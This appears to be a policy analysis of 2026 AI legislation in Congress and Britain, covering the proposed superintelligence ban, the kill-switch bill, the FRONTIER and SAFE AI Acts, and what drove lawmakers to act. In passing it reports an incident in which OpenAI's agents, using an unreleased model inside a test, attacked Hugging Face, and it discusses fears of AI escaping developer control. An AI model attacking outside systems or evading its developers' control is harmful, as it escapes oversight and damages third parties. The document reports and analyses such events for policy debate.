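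Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that more than 40 passed. The industry lost badly on either count, but Landes writes that people mainly objected to higher utility bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure.

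### The bills by the danger they name

The main proposals of the summer and autumn named quite different dangers.

| Proposal and sponsors | Danger | Main measure | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI that matches or exceeds human thinking, or could dominate people | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI until safety rules exist | In committee in both chambers |
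| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran) | A powerful system that someone urgently needs to stop | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government may order them to | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Independent assessments, and a power to suspend a company's AI development | Introduced in July and since revised by Trahan |
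| Draft by Amy Klobuchar, with Cruz and John Thune | Nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible | Developers test models with government experts | Not introduced by mid-September |

Sanders and Casar's proposal comes closest to what people who fear extinction want. Its definition of superintelligence includes a system able to overthrow the American government. Landes reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. No Republican had sponsored the ban when Sanders and Casar announced it.

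The kill-switch bill had one sponsor from each party. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

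However, the bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and began inside a test.

The FRONTIER Act would create a senior post in the Commerce Department to license independent assessors. The original version would also have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan, a Democrat, has rewritten it so that stricter state laws would still apply. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not formally joined the new version.

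Klobuchar's draft had the most powerful backers, since Thune leads Senate Republicans and Cruz chairs the committee that handles much technology law. The draft revises a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Nuclear and biological weapons are also the dangers on the list that governments know best.

This pattern fits the policy-fit explanation, because the proposals about familiar dangers attracted more senior Republicans than the one about superintelligence. But the Sanders–Casar bill also has by far the harshest measures. A Republican might accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and still refuse to support a ban with 20-year prison sentences, so we can't tell from the list of sponsors whether the bill's focus on superintelligence or its measures put people off.

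By early December there were stronger bills that fit the pattern less neatly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release.

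The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. That could stop AI systems from building their successors without people, which has long been one of the AI safety community's main worries. Celeste Maloy, one of the draft's three authors, is a Republican. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

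None of these proposals has become law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth most senior post, hoped to pass the kill-switch bill before that Congress ended on 3 January. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, but some future committee chairs were resisting a separate AI committee because it would take work from their own committees.

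### Did the incidents do the work?

Several legislators said they were responding to the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal asked OpenAI about it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited it when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have government experts write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Mynet's Turkish article *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* also credits the incident with making lawmakers more aware of the danger.

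An incident makes an advocate's case easier to explain. Before July, someone who wanted to convince a senator that AI agents might escape their developers' control had to explain how models work and then describe an experiment. After the July incident, they could name a company where something had gone wrong, and the senator could want to know what had happened without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

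The dates suggest this was only part of the cause. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the rush of proposals on 9 September. Congress's usual August recess explains some of the delay, but the proposals came within days of Coxon's warning, not when members first returned. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June, before the attack. Lieu and Moran probably did not write the kill-switch bill in two days, and its exemption for testing suggests they had a different kind of incident in mind.

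Congress can respond much faster when an incident fits existing policy, as a dispute over chips in November shows. Allegations that a major Nvidia customer had helped get restricted chips into China received new attention, and within weeks Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Legislators had several bills ready, America already had export controls, and both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. The Hugging Face case had none of these advantages.

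### Had earlier warnings prepared legislators?

Another possibility is that the incidents confirmed what some legislators had already heard. A politician could reasonably have treated the attack as a failure of computer security at one company, which called for stronger protections and perhaps a fine. Politicians had to know the idea of losing control of AI already to see the attack as an early case of it.

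The sponsors of the most relevant bills already knew the argument about existential risk. Lieu signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and the forum post on ControlAI reports finding no other sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the group's campaign. Blumenthal was planning a licensing system for AI companies that year. In Britain, Sobel had proposed emergency shutdown powers four months before the attack, and ControlAI could draft his September bill because it had been working on the subject for years.

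The group had been preparing in America too. After Coxon's resignation, Miotti wrote in the opinion article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared a draft ban with congressional offices from both parties over the previous months. According to the Turkish account, the group also advised on the Sanders–Casar bill. Earlier warnings therefore explain fairly well who wrote the bills and why some of them mention superintelligence.

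They are a weaker explanation for everyone else's sudden interest. García Martínez found that most British politicians knew little about AI, and the American advocate she quotes found the same in Congress. By the spring, ControlAI had briefed 18 of the 535 members of Congress. Many of the legislators who spoke up in September were probably hearing the argument properly for the first time.

### Did insiders matter more?

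Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Coxon's warning was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". Hinton and others had already been speaking to politicians for three years, but Coxon, an employee who left a young company in alarm during a summer of incidents, evidently reached people they had not. Gallego and Jeffries then used the executives' call for a slowdown as a reason to act.

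Earlier resignations help separate the effect of insiders from that of incidents. Hinton left Google in 2023, and several safety researchers had left OpenAI by the spring of 2025 after losing trust in it. Newspapers covered these departures, and García Martínez used them in her briefings, but they led to nothing like the rush of legislative action in September 2026. Between the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, House members introduced two bills, at least one of them based on an earlier draft, and Sanders and Casar announced a third. Dozens of legislators acted only after both an incident and a warning from inside the industry. The comparison is rough, because an election was also approaching and AI had become far more capable since 2023.

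Insiders' authority also has limits. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Congress passed no law on frontier models. In 2026 Trump treated their request for a slowdown as a reason for suspicion. When their companies did reach an agreement with the president, it let them police themselves.

Some opponents questioned whether the insiders were acting independently. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn that AI could destroy civilisation and donate to liberal causes. Some of these groups have ties to people at Anthropic. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Other industry allies suggested that the warnings were a campaign to help Democrats.

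Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, and Anthropic has said its safety work is sincere. The *Wall Street Journal* report gives no evidence of coordination beyond the personal ties. Advocates did take advantage of the moment. Miotti called the outcry "a prime opportunity", and his group already had a bill to offer. But a group that has campaigned for a ban for years would have done that whether or not it knew Coxon was about to resign. Cruz worked with Klobuchar on her bill despite the charge, so he seems to have thought at least some of the danger was real, whatever he suspected about the messenger.

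### Who still has to be persuaded

The new Democratic majorities cannot override a Trump veto alone. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need all their own members plus 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the White House's framework for legislation. In that March framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, but does not list loss of control. Democrats who follow his advice may get a law, but they would have to find a way to include provisions on the dangers that prompted the September bills.

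Other advocates hope that public pressure will change what Republicans can accept. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, is more hopeful than she was a year ago because voters are paying attention and the states keep passing laws.
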